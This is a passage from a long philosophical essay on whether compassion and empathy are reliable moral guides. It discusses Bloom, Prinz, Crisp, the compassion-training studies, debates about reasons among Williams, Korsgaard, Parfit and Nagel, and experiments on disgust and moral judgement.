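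Bennett advises us to keep testing our principles against our sympathies. Huck never thinks of doing this. He assumes that the morality he grew up with is the only one, so he gives up on morality and decides to do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks Huck would have done better to change his principles and rely on the new ones when he was feeling mean. But Bennett refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque". He thinks it was right to fight Hitler, and that a soldier tempted towards pacifism by the horrors of that war should have stuck to his principles.

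The soldier therefore cannot tell which kind of case he is in. We know Huck's sympathy was right because we already know slavery is wrong. Huck felt his sympathy as weakness, and a mother who sends the doctor away might feel hers the same way.

### Whether compassion only stands in for reasons

Michael Brady, in *Emotional Insight* (2013), argues that the comparison with perception fails when someone asks for reasons. If a friend asks how you know a tomato is red, you can say that you are looking at it, and that is normally enough. If she asks why you think your neighbour is badly off, you can't just say that you feel compassion for him. She will want to know what has happened to him. Perhaps his landlord has evicted him. The eviction is a reason both for thinking him badly off and for feeling compassion, and once you have mentioned it, the compassion adds nothing to the case. Brady concludes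 that an emotion is at best a stand-in for the real reasons, useful until we find them.

Defenders of the perceptual theory can say that perception sometimes works like this too. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a bird before she can say which features she recognised it by. But if another birdwatcher doubts her, she will look again for the markings rather than expect him to accept that it just looked like a warbler. Brady's point still holds, because the markings settle the question.

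A different reply is that people would often miss the reasons if they felt nothing. Brady accepts a version of this, since he thinks an emotion's main value is that it holds our attention on something until we understand it better. A teacher might feel sorry for a quiet boy in her class without knowing why, keep an eye on him, and notice after a week that he never has any lunch. The boy's hunger was a reason to help him before she noticed it, but a colleague who saw him every day and felt nothing for him did not notice it.

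The reply works for the teacher because she went on to find out what was wrong. Huck's feeling for Jim could have led him to ask whether one person can own another, but he stopped thinking about right and wrong instead, and later he joined in tormenting Jim. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to free themselves from bad moral assumptions. Attending to what an emotion picks out also helps only those who are prepared to find that the emotion was wrong. Othello's jealousy made him very attentive to Desdemona, and everything he noticed seemed to confirm his suspicions. Someone who feels sorry for a plausible liar may collect excuses for him in the same way.

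Compassion may also help people grasp how bad suffering is, a role that Brady's objection leaves out. Rousseau says of other people's suffering that "to see it without feeling it is not to know it". Bennett discusses Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became close to a pacifist. Owen's poem about a man choking in a gas attack contains little that readers couldn't have learned from a newspaper, but it can change how bad they take such a death to be. If people who know all the facts sometimes still need feeling to grasp how much those facts matter, then feeling isn't only a stand-in.

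But a feeling can also make something seem worse than it is. Suppose the couple had read that the illness was painful, then visited a hospital ward, met children who had it, and came home much more certain that they shouldn't conceive. They may have properly understood the pain for the first time, or they may have been shocked by an unusually bad afternoon. Their friend can help them find out which by asking what they saw. If they tell her that the children wake in pain most nights and that the drugs no longer help, she can weigh that for herself and ask a doctor whether it is typical.

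## The case for concern without shared feeling

Some recent critics of empathy would tell the couple to distrust what they felt on the hospital ward. These critics want people to care just as much about sick children, but they think people can care about suffering without sharing it and make better decisions that way.

### Bloom's spotlight

The psychologist Paul Bloom, in *Against Empathy* (2016), defines empathy as coming to experience the world as you think someone else does. He objects mainly to feeling other people's pain. He considers understanding what others feel, without feeling it yourself, to be just a form of intelligence that both doctors and con men have.

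In *Against Empathy* (Carnegie Council, 2016), a talk about his book of the same name, Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. It lights up a small area, and people tend to point it at those who are attractive or similar to themselves. He cites a study in which male football fans had their brains scanned while they watched another man receive electric shocks. If the man supported their own team, the fans' brains responded partly as if they were in pain themselves. If he supported a rival team, this response weakened and areas linked with pleasure became more active.

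Bloom also says that empathy doesn't respond to the number of people suffering. When a young American, Natalee Holloway, disappeared in Aruba in 2005, US television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, which killed at least tens of thousands of people. This is indirect evidence, because viewers may have followed the Holloway story out of curiosity about a mystery.

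Bloom's example of Willie Horton is better. When Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, the state let some prisoners out on temporary leave. One of them, Horton, assaulted one person and raped another while he was out, and the state ended the programme. According to Bloom, analyses even at the time suggested that the programme was reducing the number of assaults, rapes and murders. If so, ending it led to more victims. But nobody knew who the programme had saved, so people could feel only for Horton's two victims.

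Bloom also argues that empathy for victims can make people cruel to whoever they blame, which is much the same complaint the Stoics made about compassion. He says that lynch mobs in the American South typically acted on stories about the rape of white women. In an experiment, he and his colleagues had people read an invented story about kidnappers in Egypt or Kenya who tortured and killed journalists. The more empathic the participants were, the more willing they were for the American government to strike back. But someone who cared about the journalists without sharing their pain might also have wanted revenge.

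Bloom's alternative is "rational compassion", which means caring about others and wanting to relieve their suffering without feeling their pain, and working out what would help before acting. For example, a tourist who gives a coin to a begging child may be supporting a gang that enslaves and maims children. If he had rational compassion, he would find this out and give his money to someone else. Bloom also describes visiting doctors with his uncle, who had cancer. His uncle got on best with those who were calm and honest and didn't echo his anxiety.

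Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Empathy, Anger, and the Richness of Life* (2017) that Bloom's case against empathy is mainly practical and less absolute than his slogans. It concerns what empathy leads people to do, so it doesn't show that empathy is unfitting. A man who shares his sister's grief at a funeral isn't making a mistake about her loss, even if he is too upset to help her.

### Prinz on whether morality needs empathy

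Jesse Prinz argues that morality doesn't depend on empathy. Tax evasion, he objects, has no definite victim to empathise with. He is a sentimentalist, so he isn't trying to remove emotion from ethics. Camassa (2019), in *I Don't Want Your Compassion!*, examines his argument in three parts, on moral judgement, moral development and moral conduct.

To illustrate moral judgement without shared feeling, Prinz imagines eating the last cookie from a packet he has been sharing with a friend, who is delighted that he ate it. He can share her delight and still feel guilty, because he thinks he was greedy and should have offered her the cookie. His guilt can't have come from sharing her feelings, since she didn't mind. People also condemn acts that leave nobody to empathise with, such as desecrating the grave of someone with no living relatives.

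Camassa accepts this part of the argument, which refutes the view that every moral judgement comes from empathy felt at the time. It doesn't refute Kauppinen's view that people form principles through empathy in simple cases and can later apply them without feeling empathy.

Many psychologists suspect that psychopaths behave badly because they lack empathy. Prinz replies that psychopaths feel no emotion deeply, so their behaviour can't show that a lack of empathy in particular is to blame. He thinks children with normal emotions can learn right from wrong through punishment, the withdrawal of affection, praise and the example of adults.

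Camassa answers that parents often ask a child who has hit his sister, "How would you feel if she did the same to you?" A child who had only heard that hitting was wrong might think of it as his mother's rule. The question helps him see why his mother has the rule. But he might see this by understanding that his sister hurts, without feeling the hurt himself. Camassa counts this understanding as one kind of empathy, and Bloom doesn't object to it, so they disagree less than they seem to.

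Bloom, who studies very young children, adds that they show kindness and concern while their empathy, in his sense, is still slow and unreliable. Kurth mentions infants who, by nine months, looked sad at a stranger's distress. This may be evidence against Bloom's claim, though their sadness could have been emotional contagion.

Prinz claims that emotions other than empathy can move people to do what is right. Camassa illustrates this with a student, M., who is staying in a hostel the night before an important exam. He finds an elderly homeless woman stumbling barefoot along the corridor. She smells so bad that he stops a few steps away, and when she falls he thinks of going to his room and phoning reception. Then he feels guilty, helps her up and takes her to the toilet. M. can't say whether he acted from responsibility, guilt or the hope of feeling proud of himself, but he knows he wasn't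 empathising with her, because he was too busy fighting his disgust.

Empathy isn't always necessary for helping someone. But M. might not have felt guilty if he had never learned to care what happened to people like her, and we can't tell from the story how he learned that.

### Crisp's rational concern

Bloom wants to keep compassion as a moral guide and drop empathy. The philosopher Roger Crisp uses "compassion" to mean sharing in others' suffering, and he thinks a good person would act from rational concern for others instead. He objects that compassion depends too much on chance. Someone who happens to see a news report about a famine may give to famine relief, but if she had watched another channel, she might have seen a report about neglected tropical diseases and given to a health charity. Crisp also worries that people feel most compassion for those who resemble them, so the compassion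 of the rich may go largely to other rich people.

Rational concern would also depend partly on chance, because nobody can be concerned about a disease they have never heard of. But a rationally concerned viewer would at least ask whether there were worse problems than the one on the screen.

The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler gave a reason to doubt that rational concern is enough. He thought that if people never felt hunger, thirst or pain, they would neglect their bodies even if they knew what their bodies needed. People who are indifferent to pain do knowingly let themselves come to harm. Similarly, Butler thought, knowing that others are suffering won't reliably make us help them unless we also feel something. This is plausible for most people, but the feeling needn't be shared pain, since warm concern might work just as well.

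### What the training studies found

Bloom bases his claim that warm concern differs from shared pain on research by Tania Singer, Olga Klimecki and their colleagues. The research began with Matthieu Ricard, a Buddhist monk who had meditated for decades. As Singer describes it, he lay in a scanner and thought about neglected children he had seen in a documentary about an orphanage. When he only shared their pain, he became very distressed, and the brain areas that usually respond to other people's pain were active. When he generated compassion, he reported warmth and a wish to help, and the activity was in areas linked with reward and affection.

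One monk can't show what other people are like, so the researchers turned to beginners. *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013) reports on 28 women who trained in compassion and 30 who learned a memory technique. Each group had a six-hour course and then practised in evening classes and at home. The women in the compassion group pictured someone they loved and wished that person well, then gradually extended the wish to strangers and to people in general. Before and after training, both groups watched short silent films in the scanner, half of people in distress and half of everyday life, and rated their feelings after each one.

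After the compassion training, the women reported more positive feelings, even about the films of people in distress. Their negative feelings didn't change, though the researchers had expected them to fall.

In the later study, which Klimecki and Singer (2017) describe in *The Compassionate Brain*, participants trained first in empathy and then in compassion. For about the first week, they imagined other people's suffering as their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". By the end of this training, they felt worse during the films of everyday life as well as during the distressing ones.

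*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that 25 women in this study did the emotional training and 28 did memory training, and that the researchers didn't assign them at random. Women who practised more didn't show larger effects, which is surprising if the practice caused the changes. In the 2013 study, the researchers also encouraged participants to use their training during the final films. If a woman is asked how warm she feels after a week of learning to feel warmth, she may partly be reporting how well she has done the exercise.

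This objection applies less to the brain scans. *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2014) reports that compassion training and empathy training raised activity in networks that didn't overlap. But *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* cites a meta-analysis of 16 imaging studies that linked compassion to the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, where Singer's group locates the response to other people's pain. Compassion and empathy probably differ, but they may not use separate brain systems.

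These results give Bloom less support than he suggests. He says that in compassion "you don't feel their pain". Yet the women in the first study felt as bad about the distressing films after compassion training as before it, and Klimecki and Singer call this a "sustained sharing of negative feelings". In the second study, the compassion training only undid the extra distress the empathy training had caused. So the women seem to have felt warmth in addition to the pain they would ordinarily have felt. Singer also thinks that in people without training, empathy usually comes before compassion, though Ricard can apparently go straight to compassion.

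Bloom also says that compassion makes people better helpers. The researchers measured helping with a computer game in which two players look for treasure, worth real money, in a maze. When a gate blocks one player's path, she may need the other to use a scarce key to let her through. People helped more after training in compassion than they had before, but not after training their memories. This is good evidence that compassion training can affect behaviour as well as mood. But no group trained only in empathy played the game, so we don't know whether such a group would have helped less. In another study, people who had trained in compassion were more likely to give up their seat to someone on crutches, but so were people who had trained in mindfulness.

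Longer studies suggest that people can learn compassion, though the gains are modest. Singer's ReSource project followed 332 people. Two groups took three-month courses in attention, care for others and perspective-taking, in different orders. A third group took only the care course, and a fourth had no training. *Differential benefits of mental training types* reports that compassion rose most after the care course. But the effect depended on the order of the courses, and only the group that took the care course straight after the attention course had a clear advantage over the untrained group. *Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice*, a randomised trial of training by app, reports that compassion for others rose by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation.

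### Whether rational compassion is a feeling

If rational compassion is a feeling, Bloom may seem only to have swapped one feeling for another. If it isn't, he has to explain what moves people to act on it.

Bloom says this concern is a feeling. He agrees with Hume that people need an emotional push as well as a correct calculation, and he thinks guilt, shame and the desire for a better world can supply that push. In a passage that Yale Alumni Magazine's *Quoted* reprints, he connects being a good person with "distanced feelings of compassion and kindness".

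Replacing one feeling with another may still be worthwhile. Empathy needs a particular person to feel with, even an imagined one. Bloom points out that compassion doesn't, so people can feel it for disaster victims in general or for people not yet born. The couple could therefore be concerned about a child of theirs without picturing one in a hospital bed.

But warm concern can be partial too. The women in the compassion training started with someone they loved because warmth comes most easily towards loved ones, and they had to practise extending it to strangers. A mother who doesn't share her son's misery at being unemployed may still use her connections to get him a job that someone else deserved. Her compassion will be fair only if she also reasons about who else is affected, as Hume and Smith thought people must do with sympathy.

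Bloom also relies on moral standards that don't come from compassion. He says in the Carnegie Council talk that he believes in moral facts, and that he couldn't call empathy a moral mistake without them. He thinks it would be wrong to save one person at the expense of eight. On his view, compassion can motivate someone to save the eight, but it doesn't make saving them right.

Crisp has more to explain, because he wants concern to come from reason. He could agree with Kant that seeing a reason to help is enough to move a person, which Hume would deny. Or he could say that rational concern includes a lasting desire for other people's suffering to end. But a person with that desire could have compassion in Sverdlik's sense, so Crisp would be objecting only to shared pain.

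### Directing empathy on purpose

Some defenders of empathy think that people want others to share their feelings, whether or not this leads to better decisions. In Camassa's example, Alice tells her partner Samuel about a problem. He listens carefully for ten minutes, thinks it over and suggests a solution. She then says he never listens. Camassa thinks that Samuel has something like rational compassion, and that Alice wanted him to feel with her.

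He may be right about Alice, but Bloom's uncle wanted something else from his doctors. Alice might also have been content if Samuel had understood that she didn't want advice yet, and he could have understood that without becoming upset himself.

Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, defend empathy as a moral guide. They concede to Bloom and Prinz that we naturally empathise more with people close to us and can't empathise with large numbers of people. But they argue that empathising means imagining what others feel, which we can do deliberately, so reason can partly correct these faults. Since empathising with people leads us to care about them, choosing well whom to empathise with should improve what we care about.

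Bloom accepts that people can direct their empathy "by acts of will". The woman who had to choose between the flood appeal and the famine appeal could do this. After noticing that the flood moved her only because she knew the streets, she could spend a few minutes imagining a day without food for one family in the famine. She would still need arithmetic to work out how many such families there were. But once she had used reasoning to decide where to direct her empathy, it might make her care enough to send the money.

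When people deliberately empathize with a stranger, they are likely to imagine that person's life less accurately the more it differs from their own. Bloom says that as a white man he can't really know what it is like to be a black child who is afraid of the police, and that he would do better to listen to black people. Deliberate empathy can also be painful. The women who practised it for a week ended up feeling worse even about ordinary scenes. But their training was intensive, and Persson and Savulescu's proposal doesn't require people to share suffering all day.

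Under this proposal, the couple wouldn't have to forget what they felt on the ward, but they would also imagine the life of a child without the illness, perhaps after an afternoon with a friend's healthy children. The two afternoons wouldn't make them feel that a healthy child was three times as likely, so they would have to remember that.

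## Whether the reason to help lies in the feeling or in the suffering

A woman visiting her father in hospital hears the man in the next bed groaning. His bell has fallen out of his reach. She feels compassion for him and goes to find a nurse. Bloom would ask whether she shares the man's pain or only cares about it, but either way she seems to have a good reason to go. Philosophers disagree about what her compassion has to do with that reason.

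Suppose a woman feels compassion for a man in pain and has a reason to fetch the nurse. Her compassion might create that reason, much as a promise to him would. Or it might be a condition for having the reason. A concert across town is a reason to catch a bus only for someone who likes music, though she goes for the concert, not for her own liking of it. The man's pain might likewise be a reason only for people who care about him or could come to care. Or compassion might be evidence of a reason that everyone already has. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a couple deciding where to eat feel a tug when one of them mentions a restaurant's enormous onion rings. The tug is an imperfect sign that the onion rings are a reason to go.

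### A pill against compassion

Suppose the woman has a pill in her handbag that would remove her compassion. If the feeling gave her the reason to help, taking the pill would deal with it as well as fetching the nurse would. Some reasons do work this way. For someone giving up smoking, a pill that removed the craving would be at least as good as a cigarette. But the woman's pill would leave the man groaning with his bell on the floor, and hardly anyone would say she had dealt with the problem.

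The pill test refutes the idea that a compassionate person's reason for helping is to get rid of a feeling. That idea describes personal distress, which a train passenger can relieve by changing carriages. The test doesn't refute the more careful view that the reason comes from the wish for the man's suffering to end, because taking the pill would not fulfil that wish.

Darwall (2003), in *Desires, Reasons, and Causes*, gives this reply to a similar argument by Jonathan Dancy. Followers of Hume think that desires give people reasons to act, but that nobody has a reason to have one desire rather than another. Dancy infers that people may drop any desire they like, and that a desire they are free to drop can't give them a reason. Darwall answers that dropping a desire gets in the way of satisfying it. As long as the woman wants the man's pain to stop, she has a reason not to take the pill,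 because afterwards she wouldn't bother to fetch the nurse.

But suppose she takes the pill by accident, thinking it is an aspirin. The man is in just as much pain as before, yet her reason to help is gone if it came from her wish. Someone who accepts this could say that she was never thinking about her wish, since people who want something usually think about the thing they want. That is a fair description of wanting, but it doesn't explain why taking the wrong pill should affect whether she has a reason to fetch the nurse.

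Dancy also argues that a desire adds nothing to the reasons behind it. If the woman listed the man's pain, the bell on the floor and her own compassion as her reasons for fetching the nurse, she would be counting his pain twice, because it is why she feels compassion. Parfit (2001) reaches the same conclusion in *Rationality and Reasons*. He says that if an aim is worth achieving, that is a reason both to want it and to pursue it, and people would have this reason even if they didn't want it.

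He adds that if reasons come from desires, stronger desires will usually give stronger reasons. The woman might feel twice as much for a handsome patient as for a plain one in equal pain, but it would be odd to conclude that she had a stronger reason to help the handsome one.

Parfit accepts that some reasons depend on a desire. If the woman would lie awake all night after ignoring the man, that is a reason to help him, and she wouldn't have it if she didn't care. But the reason comes from the bad night, not from the desire itself. The pill would remove this reason completely, so it can't be her main one.

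Ruth Chang makes the best case that desires sometimes create reasons. Tanyi's *Reason and Desire* discusses her counterexample to arguments like Dancy's. Chang points to what she calls affective desires, which are roughly cases of feeling like doing something. A man who would enjoy two ice creams equally may have more reason to choose the pistachio because he feels like pistachio. Compassion might settle some choices this way. If a hospital volunteer has time to read to only one of two equally lonely patients, and feels drawn to one of them, that may be a reason to choose him. But it is a small reason, and a volunteer who felt drawn to neither would still have a reason to read to somebody.

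### A man who feels nothing

On a frosty night, a man with a phone in his pocket passes a neighbour who has slipped and broken her hip. He feels no compassion for her, and he doesn't mind what anyone will think of him. If people have a reason to help only when they care, he may have no reason to call an ambulance.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams argues that a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to be motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from the motivations he already has. Williams calls such reasons internal. For example, someone who wants a gin and tonic and doesn't know that his glass contains petrol has no reason to drink what is in it, because his wish to do so depends on a false belief. A person may also have reasons that he hasn't noticed.

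Williams includes loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response among a person's motivations, and he thinks imagination can give people new ones. The man with the phone might picture himself lying on the ice, or remember his mother's fall, and begin to care. If so, he had a reason to call all along. The woman who took the wrong pill may also still have a reason to help, if her principles or her love for her father could lead her to care about the man in the next bed. So Williams doesn't make reasons depend on what people feel at the time.

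Williams argues for his view from the fact that people sometimes act for reasons. Any reason must therefore be able to explain what someone does, and it can do so only by motivating him. His example is Henry James's story of Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. If the family are right regardless of what Owen cares about, he should be able to see this by thinking correctly, and be moved by it. But Williams can't see how Owen's thinking could lead him there unless one of his existing motivations already supported joining, in which case the reason would be internal.

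Suppose the man with the phone has imagined his neighbour's pain as vividly as he can, and still doesn't care. Williams has to say that the man has no reason to call an ambulance. We can call him cruel or selfish, and say that things would be better if he were different, but Williams thinks it is "bluff" to call him irrational. Williams also leaves open how "he ought to call" is related to "he has a reason to call", so he needn't say that the man may walk on. People this callous are probably rare. Williams discusses a patient who claims to have no interest in his own health, and notes that we could seldom be sure this was true.

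Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that Williams's argument is not enough on its own. A patient may want to get well, know that injections would cure him, and stay at home because he is terrified of needles. He still has a reason to go, but fear stops him from responding to it. The man with the phone may also have a reason to which he fails to respond. Whether he does depends on what reason requires of people. If it requires them only to pursue what they already care about, Williams is right. But if reason includes a principle like Kant's, which rules out a policy of never helping people in need, a fully rational person would be moved by that principle.

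According to Korsgaard, doubts about whether reason can move people depend on doubts about whether it provides principles for action. This is a good reply to Williams, but it doesn't show that reason includes a principle of helping others. A Kantian still needs Kant's own argument to show that.

In *Reasons and motivation*, Parfit (1997) rejects Williams's conclusion and holds that all reasons are external, so none depends on what the person could come to care about. On his view, the neighbour's pain gives the man with the phone a reason to call an ambulance, whatever he cares about.

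Parfit thinks that nobody can explain in simpler terms what a reason is. Williams would find that unhelpful, because he wanted to know what a claim about external reasons could mean. Parfit also thinks that if people know all the relevant facts, the rational thing for them to do is whatever they have most reason to do. So he seems committed to calling the callous man irrational.

Parfit's best example is a person's own agony. If reasons depend only on what someone cares about now, a man who didn't care about the agony he would suffer next week would have no reason to avoid it. Someone who thinks reasons come from desires could answer that he will certainly want the agony to stop when it comes, and that this future desire counts too. But if a desire he doesn't yet have can give him a reason, it is harder to explain why his neighbour's desire for her pain to stop can't give him one. The defender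 could reply that the future desire, unlike the neighbour's, will be his own.

The arguments on both sides may persuade few people who don't already agree with them. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that examples which conflict with Williams's view don't convince anyone who lacks the relevant intuition, and that a flaw in an argument for the view doesn't show the view to be false. The first point applies to the example of the callous man, and the second to the flaw Korsgaard found.

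Vogelstein suggests a different way to criticise the callous man. He argues in *Morality, reasons, and sentiments* that moral reasons are reasons to feel compassion and respect rather than reasons to act, and that every possible moral agent has them. This fits a common reaction to the man, that he ought to care and not just call. Williams could ask how someone can have a reason to feel what no amount of thinking would lead him to feel. But that question is less of a problem for reasons to feel than for reasons to act, because people say that compassion is a fitting response to a broken hip without first checking who can feel it.

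### Whether anyone's pain gives everyone a reason

Nagel (1986), in *The View from Nowhere*, thinks that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. He imagines two people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour one, but he can't see why he has any reason to want the neighbour to get a painkiller. Nagel thinks this is a crazy thing to wonder, because the neighbour's pain is awful too, and its awfulness gives him a reason to want it relieved.

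Nagel knows that this isn't a proof, but he tries to show that the alternative is strange. Suppose that pain gave a reason to relieve it only to the person who had it (an agent-relative reason). Then someone with a headache would have to believe that he had a reason to take an aspirin but that, viewed from outside, there was no reason for him to have one. Nagel thinks it is more natural to say that pain gives an agent-neutral reason, one that anybody has. He adds that when people are in pain, their awareness that it is bad doesn't involve the thought that it is their own. They are aware that "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it."

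Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that two people's pains can be equally awful without giving either person a reason to care about the other's. Two climbers may be equally keen to reach a summit, but Nagel doesn't think this gives either one a reason to want the other to get there. Nagel believes pains differ from personal projects in this respect. Thomas Hill finds the contrast plausible in Nagel's examples but doubts that it holds in general.

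Nagel's claim about what pain is like doesn't fully answer Carlson. Someone who looks out the window and says it is raining doesn't say where, because the place is obvious. People in pain may not mention themselves for the same reason. Still, few people lying beside a groaning man would seriously wonder why his pain mattered, and Nagel is right to ask for some reason to think it matters only to him.

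If Nagel is right, the callous man has a reason to want his neighbour's pain to stop. It doesn't follow that he must drop everything to help her, because Nagel allows that people's own projects and the rights of others can also give them reasons, but a phone call would take him almost no effort.

Compassion would then be evidence of a reason that everyone already had. Darwall describes how a desire can be evidence of reasons that someone has forgotten. A nurse at the end of her shift might feel uneasy about leaving a patient without remembering why, until his chart reminds her that nobody has given him his evening painkiller. As Brady would expect, her concern then adds no reason to help beyond his need for the drug.

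### Mercy and consolation

Suppose a judge feels compassion for a thief who is dying of cancer and gives him a shorter sentence. The reason for mercy must be something about the thief, such as how little time he has left, even though her feeling seems to change what she has reason to do. If her compassion created the reason, an identical thief before a colder judge would have no claim to the same treatment, which would be unfair. The colder judge ought to take the same fact into account.

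Compassion does seem to matter, however, when a woman forgives a debt, because it is her money. Her cousin owes her a thousand pounds and has lost his job. She has a right to ask for the money, but she feels sorry for him and tells him to forget it. Another lender in her position might reasonably ask him to repay it over two years.

According to Darwall, if a one-year-old doesn't want her broccoli, that is no reason in itself for her parents to stop trying to feed it to her. When she is middle-aged, it is a reason for them to leave her alone, because they should respect her as an independent person. He thinks people can respect themselves in the same way, by giving their desires and values some weight because they are their own. So the lender may let her compassion count when she decides what to do with her money. The judge can't do this, because she isn't deciding on her own behalf. But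 even the lender feels compassion because her cousin is in trouble, and if he turned out to have a good job and a new car, she would no longer have the same reason to forgive the debt.

Consolation depends on feeling more directly. A man whose wife has just died doesn't need much practical help. He wants to be with someone who is sorry. A friend who feels nothing can make tea and answer the phone, but she can't give him what he most wants. Stocker's hospital patient had the same complaint about his dutiful visitor. If the friend had taken the pill that morning, she would have less reason to visit, and might do better to send someone who cared.

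Some of the friend's reasons therefore depend on her compassion, but her compassion doesn't create them. She has a reason to visit because he is grieving and her sympathy would comfort him. His grief also gives her a reason not to take the pill. The case is like those Parfit describes, in which a reason depends on a desire but comes from some other fact.

Some of the value of consolation seems to lie in the feeling itself. If the widower's friend felt nothing but hid it well, he would be just as comforted. But most people in his position would be hurt if they found out, not only because she had lied but because they wanted her to care. Some other kinds of help don't depend on feeling. An ambulance will do the woman with the broken hip just as much good if the man who calls it doesn't care.

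The theories described so far disagree about the three links. In the table, "compassion" means what the person deciding whether to help actually feels. Hume and Schopenhauer say little directly about justifying reasons, so their rows are partly extensions of their views.

| Theory | Does compassion create the reason? | Is it a condition for having the reason? | Is it evidence of the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
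| Kant | No | No, because the cold man has the same duty | Sometimes, but it needs checking against a principle |
| Schopenhauer | No, it supplies a motive | Only for moral worth | Yes, if his metaphysics is true |
| Hume, as developed by Williams | Perhaps, through the wish that suffering should end | No, but the person must be able to come to care | Only of reasons that depend on what people care about |
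| Smith and Kauppinen | No, an impartial person's feelings matter instead | No | Yes, after correction |
| Vogelstein | No, what matters is the compassion she has most reason to feel | No | Yes, when it is fitting |
| Nussbaum | No | She leaves this open | Yes, if its judgements are true |
| Döring and Tappolet | No | No | Yes, unless there are grounds for doubt |
| Bloom and Crisp | No | No | Weak evidence, which reasoning has to check |

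## What experiments show about emotion's part in moral judgement

The woman who heard a man groaning in the next hospital bed felt compassion for him and judged that somebody ought to help. Her compassion may have produced the judgement, the judgement may have produced her compassion, or his groans may have caused both. Explanatory sentimentalists, who trace moral judgements to emotions, expect a change in someone's emotions to change her judgements. Since about 2000, psychologists have tested this by making people feel disgusted, scanning brains, and questioning people whose emotions are abnormal. Few of the best-known experiments concern compassion, so applying them to her takes some care.

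### Julie and Mark

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, according to which a quick intuition, usually with some feeling in it, directly causes a moral judgement, and people then reason mainly to defend that judgement. He thinks arguments do sometimes change people's minds, but mostly in conversation, when one person's argument gives another a new intuition.

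Haidt and two colleagues told 31 students at the University of Virginia a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday in France. They decide to have sex once, for fun. She is on the pill and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer. An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for disapproving. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer brought up the contraception. The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was all right rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end. The rest still disapproved, and many admitted they couldn't explain why but insisted they knew it was wrong. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

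Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students hadn't believed the story. They asked 24 students how believable it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and the average answer was about 25. They then ran a similar interview with 28 students. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 said during the interview that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 expected bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them. When the researchers asked about this contradiction, most said they had felt pressed to answer as if no harm were possible.

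The researchers also looked for students who had no reason to disapprove. These students had to believe both that Julie and Mark did no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Of 53 students, 14 held both beliefs, and only four of the 14 had disapproved. After further interviews, one student still disapproved and couldn't reconcile this with his other views.

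Only one of the 53 students counted as dumbfounded, but 39 of the others could not have counted whatever they said. Some of them had a reason only in the sense that they thought breaking a moral rule is inherently wrong, and a sentimentalist will say that this just restates their disapproval. Royzman and colleagues also allow that some students may have expected harm because they already disapproved. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, counted people as dumbfounded if they admitted to having no reason, as 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample did.

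Some people probably condemn an act without being able to say why, but far fewer than Haidt's interviews suggest. Those who do may not be relying on emotion. A native English speaker can tell that "a red big bus" sounds wrong without knowing the rule for adjective order or feeling any emotion.

### Hypnosis, dirty desks and bitter drinks

Haidt's explanation was that the students felt a flash of revulsion at the thought of incest and knew from this that it was wrong. If so, making people feel disgusted ought to make their moral judgements harsher. Disgust is convenient to test because it can be caused by a bad smell, which has nothing to do with morality. Anger would be harder to use, since people are usually angry because they already think somebody has done wrong.

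In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain word, either "take" or "often". These people judged wrongdoing more severely when the description contained their word. Some even found fault with a student who picked discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Simone Schnall and colleagues got similar results with a novelty "fart spray". A filthy desk and a scene from the film *Trainspotting*, in which a man searches a revolting toilet for his drugs, affected only people who pay close attention to their own bodies.

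Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 experiments on the question, 19 of them unpublished. On average, disgust made moral judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which explains about 0.3% of the variation in judgements. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and only 0.03 in the unpublished ones, and the effect disappeared when they corrected statistically for missing studies. Even 0.11 may be too high, because annoyance with the experimenter, rather than disgust, could make someone seated at a filthy desk judge other people more harshly.

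Bad tastes and smells seemed to have more effect than pictures or memories. One of the largest effects came from an experiment that Prinz published with Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik in 2011. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge six acts, such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. The people who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than the others did, by more than a standard deviation.

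*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported 11 new studies that followed the same method, with 1,137 participants in total. The average wrongness rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In some analyses, people who had the bitter drink were reliably harsher than people who had water. But ratings were at least as harsh after the sweet drink, which people didn't find disgusting, so disgust is unlikely to explain the difference.

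*From the GRIM archive* (2025), a blog post that reanalyses the data from 2011, adds that the participants also seem to have rated how appalling each act was. The original article doesn't mention these ratings, and the drinks had no statistically significant effect on them.

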